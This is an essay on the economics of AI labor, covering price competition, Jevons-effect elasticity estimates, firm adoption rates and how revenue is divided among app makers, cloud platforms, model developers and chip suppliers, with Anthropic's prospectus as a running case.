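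### Room for one seller or several

Price competition can also reduce the number of competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. A model is expensive to develop, but the developer pays that cost only once, however many customers it serves. Early leaders may also have better access to data, chips and skilled staff. If competition drives prices down to running costs, only companies with outside money can keep paying for new models, and a company that outlasts its rivals could then raise its prices.

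The paper dates from GPT-4's unusually long lead, and the market has become more competitive since. But its argument doesn't require a single leader today, because several developers could remain close in capability while investors cover their losses, then drop out when the money runs short. The paper recommends that regulators keep the market open to new entrants, investigate pricing strategies and limit how far developers extend their control into neighboring markets.

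*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes another route to monopoly. The developer of a popular model collects more user data, which can make the next version better and attract more users. In the paper's economic model, one company takes the market if the data improve quality enough, relative to how quickly they become outdated, to pass a threshold. The leading developer has changed frequently since 2024, which suggests that this effect has been fairly weak so far, though it could grow if developers learn more from watching agents do paid work.

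Even if only one developer survived, the open-weight models its rivals had already released would still be available at close to the cost of running them. The survivor could therefore charge a large premium only for work those models couldn't do.

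## Whether falling prices raise or lower total spending

Competition pushes down the price of AI labor, but developers can still take in more money if customers buy enough extra work. The English economist William Stanley Jevons similarly argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. An engine that gets twice the work out of a ton of coal halves the fuel cost of that work, so people find more for engines to do. Britain's leaders feared that the country would run out of coal, and Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) quotes Jevons calling the hope that efficiency would make the supply last longer "wholly a confusion of ideas".

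The Jevons effect, or Jevons paradox, is a rise in the total use of something after people learn to use it more efficiently. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked it in January 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology shares to fall sharply. But Mint's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* notes that when efficiency improves, people usually use somewhat more, though not enough to cancel the saving. Lighting is an exception. A modern LED gives up to 110 lumens per watt, compared with about 0.06 for a Babylonian oil lamp, and people have used the improvement to light whole cities.

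### The rule for total spending

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If this elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, customers buy

Q = A·p^(−e)

where *p* is the price and *A* is the size of the market. They spend p·Q, or A·p^(1−e). When only the price changes, *A* cancels out:

new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1−e)

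Suppose the price halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending rises by 41 percent (0.5^(−0.5) ≈ 1.41). With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by 29 percent (0.5^0.5 ≈ 0.71). With an elasticity of 1, it stays the same.

The elasticity matters more when prices fall further. If prices fall thirteenfold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, spending rises 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 1.5 but by only 29 percent at 1.1. The elasticity would have to be about 1.43 for lower prices alone to triple spending that year.

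Revenue can also grow quickly when the elasticity is below one, because better models and new customers increase *A*. Elasticity is hard to measure because prices, models and the number of customers have all been changing at once.

### When higher spending brings lower profit

Suppose a developer sells a million AI engineers at $1,000 a month each, and each costs $400 a month to run. It takes in $1 billion a month and has $600 million left after running costs. If it then halves the price and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, it sells 2.83 million AI engineers and takes in $1.41 billion a month.

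If the developer has also learned to run each AI engineer on half as many chips, its unit cost falls to $200 and it has $849 million left after costs. It needs 41 percent more chips, and each chip earns as much as before. If the unit cost is still $400, the developer needs 2.83 times as many chips and has only $283 million left, down from $600 million. To keep the $600 million, it would have to sell six times as many AI engineers as it did originally, which would take an elasticity of about 2.6.

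OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 seem closer to the first case. Axios reported that the cuts followed improvements in the systems that serve the models. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped by finding calculations that the company's servers could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, so that chips spent less time idle. OpenAI hasn't published its unit costs, so outsiders can't check whether they fell as much as the price of its cheapest model, which OpenAI cut by 80 percent.

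Costs can also rise while token prices fall, because newer products use more tokens. According to Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It's more expensive than ever*, Notion, which sells productivity software, once had margins of around 90 percent, but by August 2025 about 10 percentage points of that went to its AI suppliers. That money is revenue for AI developers, but those that sell subscriptions also risk lower margins as their users consume more tokens.

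### Measured elasticities

Better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, so simply comparing models can make customers look indifferent to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of price from that of quality, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a given model became cheaper.

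In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by using 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter to compare companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Their simplest estimate, which ignored most differences in quality between models, was 0.55. It rose to 1.08 when they allowed for those differences, and to 1.11 when they compared only hosts of the same model on the same day and allowed for each host's usual popularity.

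The standard error of the last estimate is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. The estimate is also for a single host, and a customer who moves to a cheaper host adds to that host's sales without using any more AI. OpenRouter can also choose the host automatically, partly on price, so some of the measured response may not come from customers' decisions. The elasticity of the whole market is therefore lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They leave open a larger effect over several years, since firms need time to decide how to use AI.

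A promotion in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence about individual closed models. OpenAI offered its Terra and Luna models at half price on OpenRouter for 19 days, and its own price cuts took effect during the promotion. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna, which ended up 90 percent cheaper, rose 13.8-fold, and daily use of Terra, which ended up 60 percent cheaper, rose 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, which OpenAI launched on the same day as the other two and didn't discount in that period, rose only 11 percent.

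These figures imply elasticities of roughly 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. But about three quarters of the usage share the two models gained came from other developers. Price also can't explain everything, because average daily use was 38 percent higher in the six days after the discount ended than during it.

A developer can thus face an elasticity above one even if the market's is below one. Its revenue rises if it cuts its price while its rivals hold theirs, but total revenue falls if they all make the same cut. Lisk (2026), who also used OpenRouter data, found that customers switch much more readily among open models, or among proprietary ones, than between the two groups. A leader's price cut would therefore mostly take customers from its proprietary rivals, which are also the companies most likely to match it.

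Over longer periods, usage has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Walker, in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, reports that weekly usage on OpenRouter rose from half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026, while the average price per million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14. Weekly spending therefore rose about 60-fold, from roughly $385,000 to $23 million. If lower prices had caused all of the growth in usage, the elasticity would be 3.4. That is surely too high, because models also improved, agents spread and OpenRouter itself became more popular.

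The average price can also fall without any seller cutting prices, if buyers switch to cheaper models. On Vercel, it fell by 23 percent in August 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it, and more of them moved to Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. A team that made this switch and used the same number of tokens would roughly halve its bill. In the data, this would look like a price cut that attracted no new demand.

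Spending data from the autumn of 2026 suggest that lower prices had begun to add less to total spending. Customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, increased their spending on tokens by 42 percent in July but by only 1.5 percent across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Spending in October was 1.65 percent higher than in September, although customers were using more tokens. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said that "Jevons paradox broke", but added that this might not last.

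United Daily News' *No Wonder Anthropic Fell Below Its Offering Price This Week* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on a MarketWatch report, says that OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 early in the fourth. An elasticity of 1.2 still means that spending rises as prices fall, although the article treats the decline as a failure of Jevons' theory. The response to price alone may well have been weaker, since better models and new customers presumably also increased usage.

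Neither company's data represent the whole market. YipitData, a data vendor, thinks OpenRouter's users are likely to be price-sensitive. On Ramp, the top 1 percent of spenders account for 80 percent of spending on tokens, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026), so a few large companies could flatten Ramp's total by tightening their budgets.

### What decides the elasticity of cognitive work

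The elasticity depends on how many jobs become worth buying as the price falls. Suppose a company signs 1,000 large contracts a year and pays lawyers $300 to review each one. It also signs 20,000 small contracts that nobody reviews, because a review would be worth only $25. The table shows how many reviews the company would buy at different prices from an AI lawyer that does the job equally well. The prices include the cost of any checking.

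| Price of an AI review | Reviews bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0 | $0 |
| $250 | 1,000 | $250,000 |
| $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| $20 | 21,000 | $420,000 |

A company's spending on AI jumps when AI becomes cheaper than its lawyers, because the company moves all its existing legal work over at once. Further price cuts then reduce the bill until AI is cheap enough to use on small contracts too. An elasticity measured over a few months could therefore be a poor guide to how spending will respond to the next tenfold fall in price. The few months of flat spending in 2026 might mean that demand is running out, or only that prices haven't yet fallen enough for AI to be used for the next large group of jobs.

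Better models can also do jobs that earlier models couldn't, but not every job needs the extra ability. Glyman suggests that once a model is good enough for accounting, a smarter one adds little. For some of its own coding work, Ramp would accept answers that take 10 percent longer at half the price.

### Tasks that stay human

Many jobs also include tasks that AI can't do. Suppose a program costs $100,000 to make, $80,000 for people and $20,000 for AI labor. If the price of AI labor halves and each program still needs the same mix of work, the cost falls to $90,000. If the elasticity of demand for programs is 1.5, customers buy 17 percent more of them. Total spending on AI labor falls by 41 percent, while spending on people rises by 17 percent.

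This resembles Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one kind of work, work where it doesn't rise becomes relatively more expensive and can take up a growing share of costs. The usual examples are whole industries, but *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury* (Danco, 2025) suggests that the same could happen within a single job. AI would make some parts of the job very cheap, and people would earn high wages for the parts that only they can do.

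In practice a company can change the mix somewhat, for example by having AI write more tests so that people spend less time looking for bugs. If wages stay fixed and the price of the program follows its cost, the elasticity of demand for AI labor is

e = s·η + (1 − s)·σ

Here *s* is AI's share of the program's cost and *η* (eta) is the elasticity of demand for programs. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), is the percentage by which the ratio of AI work to human work rises when AI becomes one percent cheaper relative to people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that *σ* is 0.25 in software.

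With their estimate and the other numbers in the example, *e* is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.5. The elasticity of demand for programs would have to be above 4 for *e* to exceed one. If AI made up 80 percent of the cost instead, a demand elasticity of 1.2 would be enough. But when *σ* is below one, AI's share of the cost shrinks as AI gets cheaper, so *e* moves toward *σ* unless AI takes over more of the human tasks.

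Ramp's economists found signs that people still limit how much AI their companies use. Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. If agents worked around the clock, weekends should account for a larger share. Yet agents have produced most of the tokens on OpenRouter since February 2026, according to Walker. Both could be true if employees start agents on weekday mornings and check the agents' work the same day.

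### Code and finished software

Software is the best place to test whether cheap AI labor leads to much more finished work, because coding agents are widely used and much of the output is public. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared developers who used AI tools with similar developers, in a study of more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. They measured commits, the batches of changes that a developer saves to a project. Commits rose by a cumulative 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent once interactive agents were added, and 180 percent with autonomous agents, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent.

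They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. A team that writes code almost three times as fast still has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works with everything else. They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Users' time may therefore be part of the shortage, and cheaper programming does not increase it.

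Other studies also found modest effects on output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has increased developers' code contributions by 3.6 percent. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that new Python packages released since ChatGPT's launch had about 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014, but the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

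These measures miss quality improvements and software that companies build for their own use. Customers must see some value in the work, because spending on coding agents rose steeply in 2026 despite the small increase in releases. But if each extra dollar spent on code adds little software that anyone uses, customers will eventually have less reason to buy more when the price falls.

The human bottleneck could ease if agents learn to review, test and plan as competently as they write code. Companies could then replace human effort with AI much more easily, and the next price cut could increase total spending even if earlier ones had reduced it. The first developer whose agents could do this work would gain the most, because its rivals' agents would still have to wait for people to do it.

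## How fast firms adopt AI labor

A developer earns nothing from an AI agent, even a cheap and capable one, until firms give it work. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few firms try the technology first, adoption speeds up as others see the results, and adoption slows when the remaining firms have little use for the technology. The simplest such curve is the logistic curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. If that ratio doubles each year, a technology takes a little over three years to go from 10 percent of firms to 50 percent, and the same time again to reach 90 percent.

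Before an insurer can use an AI agent to settle claims, its engineers have to connect the agent to claims software that may be decades old, and its security staff have to decide which medical records the agent can read. Its lawyers want to know who pays if the agent wrongly rejects a claim. The purchasing department reviews the supplier, and claims handlers learn to check the agent's decisions. Managers may then have to reorganize the department, because settling a claim in two minutes achieves little if the payment still waits a week for a signature.

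Reorganization can take longest. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known precedent, the electrification of American factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines. Their share took roughly another 20 years to pass half. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

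Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call a related pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology spends time and money on new procedures and skills. Official statistics count the cost but leave out most of the value of those procedures and skills, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later. AI developers get paid during the dip, so their revenue can arrive well before their customers' productivity gains. They may lose that revenue if customers get tired of waiting for the gains.

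### A ceiling on revenue

A rough ceiling on yearly revenue from AI labor is

wage bill × share of the work AI can do × share of firms using it × price as a fraction of the wage

In its prospectus, Anthropic values the work that the world's knowledge workers did in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, according to the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth (2026). The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Fortune (2026) that the market for a product that does a whole job is essentially the labor market for that job. If AI could do 20 percent of knowledge work, 25 percent of firms used it, and they paid 10 percent of the human wage for that work, developers would take in $200 billion a year.

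The $40 trillion probably overstates knowledge workers' total pay. It describes economic value, which can include profits, and it equals about a third of the world economy, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion, citing the World Bank. If knowledge workers' pay came to $25 trillion, the same percentages would give $125 billion.

Revenue of $1 trillion requires a product five times as large. The table shows what that would take.

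| What changes | Share AI can do | Share of firms | Price as a fraction of the wage | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 25% | 10% | $200 billion |
| Every firm adopts | 20% | 100% | 10% | $800 billion |
| The price rises | 20% | 25% | 50% | $1 trillion |
| AI can do all knowledge work | 100% | 25% | 10% | $1 trillion |
| AI can do more and more firms adopt | 50% | 50% | 10% | $1 trillion |

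Wider adoption alone can't raise revenue to $1 trillion, even if every firm in the world uses AI. A fivefold rise in price is unlikely while several developers sell similar models. Revenue is most likely to reach $1 trillion if more firms adopt AI and it also does more of the work. Even then, if competition halved the price, revenue in the last row would be only $500 billion.

Multiplying the share of work by the price gives the fraction of its wage bill that a typical user firm spends on AI. In the $200 billion case, that is 2 percent, or $2,000 a year for an employee who earns $100,000. Researchers can compare this number with what firms actually spend.

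### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by firms. It samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and asks each one to respond every 12 weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10 percent responded last winter, or roughly 117,000 businesses. The results could be biased if AI users are more or less likely than others to respond.

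In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its survey question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so older figures aren't comparable. On the new question, between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A chart in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a summary of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, rises from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026.

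Firms have adopted AI faster than they planned to. In April they expected about 22 percent of firms to be using it by the fall. But earlier expectations were too high. According to TechInformed (2026), firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by only 14 percent.

If adoption follows a logistic curve, the Census figures imply that the ratio of users to non-users is growing by about 65 percent a year. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2028 and 90 percent by 2033. This would be much faster than the spread of electric motors but slow compared with a takeoff that lasts months. The projection uses less than a year of data and assumes nearly every firm will eventually find a use for AI.

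Large firms adopt AI at higher rates than small ones. A chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows average adoption over the six most recent surveys of 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 23.8 percent among firms with 20 to 49. An estimate of the revenue ceiling should give a firm with 10,000 employees more weight than one with ten. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption last winter at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Using 32 percent raises the ceiling from $200 billion to $256 billion, but it also means that adoption can only triple from there.

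Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it.

Other surveys report much higher adoption because they count different things. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Its data seem to come from Ramp, whose customers may well be quicker than most to buy new software. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. Employees sometimes use a chatbot without their firm deciding to adopt it, and the developer earns no revenue if the chatbot is free.

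In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its program for small-business owners, a group that doesn't represent small firms in general. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Nearly three quarters of the users paid nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), and 18 percent used agents.

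### Ten months at one software company

Surveys can't show how a firm changes after it starts using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked the engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). The company didn't limit spending on AI tools.

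Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46 percent at April 2026 usage levels. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

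The company also had to change how it worked. Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only 50 percent. By the end, automated reviewers checked 84 percent of pull requests, up from 19 percent, and people reviewed 68 percent, down from 89 percent. In code projects started before 2022, the gain from AI was too small to distinguish from zero. Old software may limit the gains from AI, as shafts and belts limited the gains from electric motors.

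Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If AI caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45 in tokens. At the July pace, an engineer who costs $150,000 a year would cost about $480 per pull request. The company could justify the bill even if many of the additional pull requests were worth much less than the old ones. These figures exclude reviewers' time and the company's other AI tools.

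The company spends $856 a month on AI per engineer, about 7 percent of what such an engineer costs and well above the 2 percent in the $200 billion case. If firms that employ 37 percent of the world's knowledge workers spent at that rate, developers would take in $1 trillion a year. However, He and colleagues consider this company an unusually favorable case. It was also buying AI for programmers, whose work suits current models better than most work does.

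### The customers in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus describes results at several customers. Salesforce reported 151 percent more effective output per developer, and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb cut the time to answer one type of research question from two months to five minutes. The newsletter Cabot Wealth points out that the results were much weaker outside software and life sciences. PayPal's sales staff saved 45 minutes a week each, and users at the International Rescue Committee saved about an hour and a half. The legal software company Legora reported savings of 4.3 hours a week per lawyer, but law firms couldn't have billed clients for those hours. The newsletter concludes that Claude offers most knowledge workers limited gains.

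Anthropic presumably chose these cases to impress investors, so it is significant that some are weak. But small savings can be worth paying for. Saving 45 minutes a week, about 2 percent of working time, is worth nearly $1,900 a year for an employee who earns $100,000. Accenture, a consulting firm that works with Anthropic, limits Claude spending to $29 a month per employee, or $348 a year, unless the employee can charge more to a particular budget.

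The criticism is stronger as a point about revenue. $348 is about a third of one percent of a $100,000 salary. If every employer of knowledge workers in the world spent that fraction of the $40 trillion, developers would take in about $140 billion, not much more than OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning in October 2026. Substantial revenue growth therefore depends on AI doing for other office workers what it has started to do for programmers.

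### Slow adoption and fast revenue

In a survey of American firms, the share using AI grew by a factor of 1.4 between November 2025 and early October 2026. Over roughly the same period, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold. If the number of firms buying from them grew at the survey's rate worldwide, and their consumer sales grew as fast as their sales to firms, spending per firm must have roughly tripled.

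The Census Bureau counts a firm once in its adoption rate, whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or a thousand agents write the firm's software. If a company has 100 engineers and its monthly AI bill rises from $42 to $856 per engineer, developers' revenue grows by nearly $1 million a year, but the adoption rate doesn't change.

Anthropic's customer figures show the same deepening. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million. Existing customers' spending had grown about ninefold, but this is less impressive under the definition OnlyCFO quotes, which includes any customer, other than individual Claude subscribers, that spent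 at least $1 in the same quarter a year earlier. A bank that tested Claude for $50 last year and now uses it throughout its software department would count as an existing customer spending more, although it has really only just adopted AI.

Anthropic gets part of its revenue from a few very large customers, but most of its recent growth came from others. Its five largest customers accounted for 36 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 ($1.7 billion) and 21 percent in the third (about $3.6 billion). Revenue from all other customers rose from $3 billion to $13.4 billion over the same period, which was about 85 percent of the total increase. Heavy spending had spread from a handful of customers to thousands, though that is still a tiny fraction of the world's firms.

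Part of this speed came from avoiding procurement checks. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic says that selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft lets it reach those companies' existing customers. A firm that already rents servers from Amazon can often add Claude to its existing account, whereas approving a new supplier might take months. Anthropic pays the cloud companies' fees partly to avoid this delay.

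### An AI that joins like a new employee

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. In their view, it can spread only as fast as people, organizations and institutions can change, however quickly the models improve. They also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it, because AI can have many users and still be used for only a small share of working hours.

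Firms today have to do a lot of tedious work to build systems around a model's weaknesses. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could bring in like a new hire, with its own accounts and access to the usual software. He thought it might arrive before firms had finished integrating earlier models, in which case the economic value of AI could jump.

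For the insurer, such a worker would remove some obstacles but not all of them.

| Obstacle | An ordinary AI tool | An AI that works like a remote employee |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Engineers connect it to the claims software | It uses the same screens as the staff |
| Data access | Security staff choose which records to open to it | It gets a new employee's permissions, if the insurer trusts it that far |
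| Liability | The insurer needs to know who pays for wrong decisions | No change |
| Procurement | The insurer reviews each tool | One review might cover many kinds of work |
| Retraining | Staff learn to use it | Staff manage it much like a colleague |
| Reorganization | Managers redesign the work around it | It can fill an existing job, but the largest savings may still need a redesign |

The study of the software company supports parts of both arguments. Much of the improvement there appeared as developers gained experience with their tools, and an AI that needed no operator could skip that delay. But the company ran short of reviewers because of the volume of finished work, and a firm that hired 1,000 capable remote workers in a week would have the same problem, whether they were people or AIs.

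Current models are also far from able to replace an employee without close supervision. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compiles figures on real work at two AI companies. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's benchmark tasks were 33 to 41 times longer. These figures may understate what agents could do for the insurer, because AI research is harder than much office work and a firm could accept more failures where work is easy to check.

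A fortyfold gap would close in under two years if task length doubled every four months. Naam doubts this, because task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. Aschenbrenner could still be right about integration once such a system exists, but we can't infer from his argument when that will be. Until then, the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply, although the Census figures suggest that shallow use will spread within years.

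### New capabilities or wider use

You and Bye attribute revenue growth to both better models and diffusion, and they think revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. They suggest that if OpenAI and Anthropic passed $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

If each new level of capability does start its own adoption curve, total revenue is the sum of these S-curves. For it to keep growing exponentially, each new market has to be larger than the last. Suppose a new capability each year opens a market worth $50 billion. Once the first few markets have filled, revenue rises by about $50 billion a year and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. For revenue to keep tripling, each new market would have to be about three times as large as the previous one. The fifth would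 be worth about $4 trillion, and the five together would come to about $6 trillion, or 15 percent of the value of all knowledge work.

Anthropic's accounts don't show which source matters more. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic credits new models with driving usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and recent models bring in most of its sales. But many customers would switch to the newest version even if they gave it the same work as the old one. Spending on jobs that the previous model couldn't do would be better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

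The distinction matters for a leader because followers can copy a capability while customers are still adopting it. Suppose a new capability has reached 10 percent of its eventual buyers and takes two years to reach 90 percent. After four months, only about 19 percent have adopted it, so a follower four months behind could compete for the other 81 percent. If that rise took six months instead, about two thirds of buyers would have adopted the capability before the follower arrived. A drop-in remote worker would thus bring the leader revenue sooner, and more of it before rivals had anything similar to sell.

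## Who keeps the money that AI labor earns

When a company pays $100 for an AI coding tool, the money may be split among six businesses. The application firm that makes the tool buys the use of a model, often through a cloud platform. The model's developer rents chips from a data-center owner, who bought them from a chip designer such as Nvidia. Nvidia pays a chip factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, to make the chips.

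The table follows the $100 down this chain, with Anthropic as the developer. Companies don't publish what share of their spending goes to each supplier, so the table assumes that the application firm spends $60 on Claude, that half of the data-center owner's rent goes to Nvidia and that half of Nvidia's production costs go to TSMC. The margins come from accounts and press reports.

| Layer | Takes in | Left after direct costs | Basis for the margin |
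|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | $100 | $40 | Assumed |
| Cloud platform | $60 | $21 | Anthropic's filing, first half of 2026 |
| Model developer | $39 | $30 | Anthropic's filing, first half of 2026 |
| Data-center owner | $33 | $4.60 | Oracle, three months to August 2025 |
| Chip designer | $16.50 | $12.40 | Nvidia, year to January 2025 |
| Chip factory | $2.10 | $1.20 | TSMC, 2024 |

The developer has $30 left after $9 of serving costs. Going by the proportions in Tom's Hardware, it spends another $24 on compute for research and internal use, which leaves $6 for staff and everything else. Nvidia, which never deals with the customer, has twice as much left.

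Of the $33 that the developer spends on compute in total, about $18 becomes gross profit for the data-center owner, Nvidia and TSMC. The rest, less than half, pays for making and running the machines.

Some rows are much less reliable than others. Application firms vary most; Notion, for example, paid only about $10 of every $100 in revenue to AI suppliers in August 2025, because much of what it sells is ordinary software. The data-center figure comes from The Information, which reported in October 2025 that Oracle kept 14 cents of each dollar it earned by renting out Nvidia chips. Oracle told investors the same month to expect it to keep 30 to 40 percent of revenue from its AI contracts. At 35 percent, the data-center owner would keep $11.55 instead of $4.60. The Nvidia and TSMC margins (75 and 56 percent) come from company accounts that are more than a year old.

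### Why the scarce layer earns the profit

Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a job that needs a model, a data center and a chip, and each costs $10 to supply. That leaves $70 to divide. If many companies can supply the model and the data center but only one can supply the chip, competition lowers the prices of the model and the data center to $10 each, and the chip company can charge $80. If a second company can then make enough equally good chips, the price of the chip also falls toward $10, and the customer keeps the $70.

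When two layers are both hard to replace, they have to bargain, and the one that can more easily do without a deal should get more of the $70. A developer with a uniquely good model could therefore keep much of the money, even with a powerful supplier, until a rival caught up.

Nvidia is the clearest case of a scarce layer in the AI supply chain collecting large profits. It took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune. If its gross margin was still about 75 percent, it had about $72 billion left after production costs. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the quarter to September. Nvidia's customers must therefore be paying for most of their chips with money from other businesses, lenders and shareholders, because AI labor does not yet earn enough to cover them.

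Nvidia is replaceable, however. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, and every model it moves to them weakens Nvidia's power to set prices. Anthropic can't easily avoid TSMC, which makes chips for most of these designers and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, has at times been unable to meet demand. If scarcity alone determined margins, TSMC's would be higher than Nvidia's. Perhaps TSMC keeps its prices down because its customers order years ahead and would fund a competitor if it charged them too much. If TSMC charged as much as its customers would pay, Nvidia would probably lose some of its profit before developers paid much more.

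Data-center owners usually have less power over price, since several companies can build data centers with the same chips. But a new data center takes more than a month to get running, so the premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 went to whoever already had spare machines.

### What the cloud platforms take

When a cloud platform sells Claude, it bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion.

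The cloud platforms' fee has risen sharply. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales they made. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to channel partners (the cloud platforms and other companies that help sell Claude) rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when its whole budget for sales, marketing and partnerships was $120 million. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, attributes only $273 million of that budget's growth to marketing and advertising. If nearly all the fees went to the cloud platforms, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of their Claude sales. The true figure is somewhat lower because other partners received some of the fees.

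Restating Anthropic's revenue with the 2025 fee therefore gives too high a figure. At the newer rate, partners' fees would reduce its third-quarter revenue from $17 billion to about $14.1 billion, compared with $15.6 billion at the older rate.

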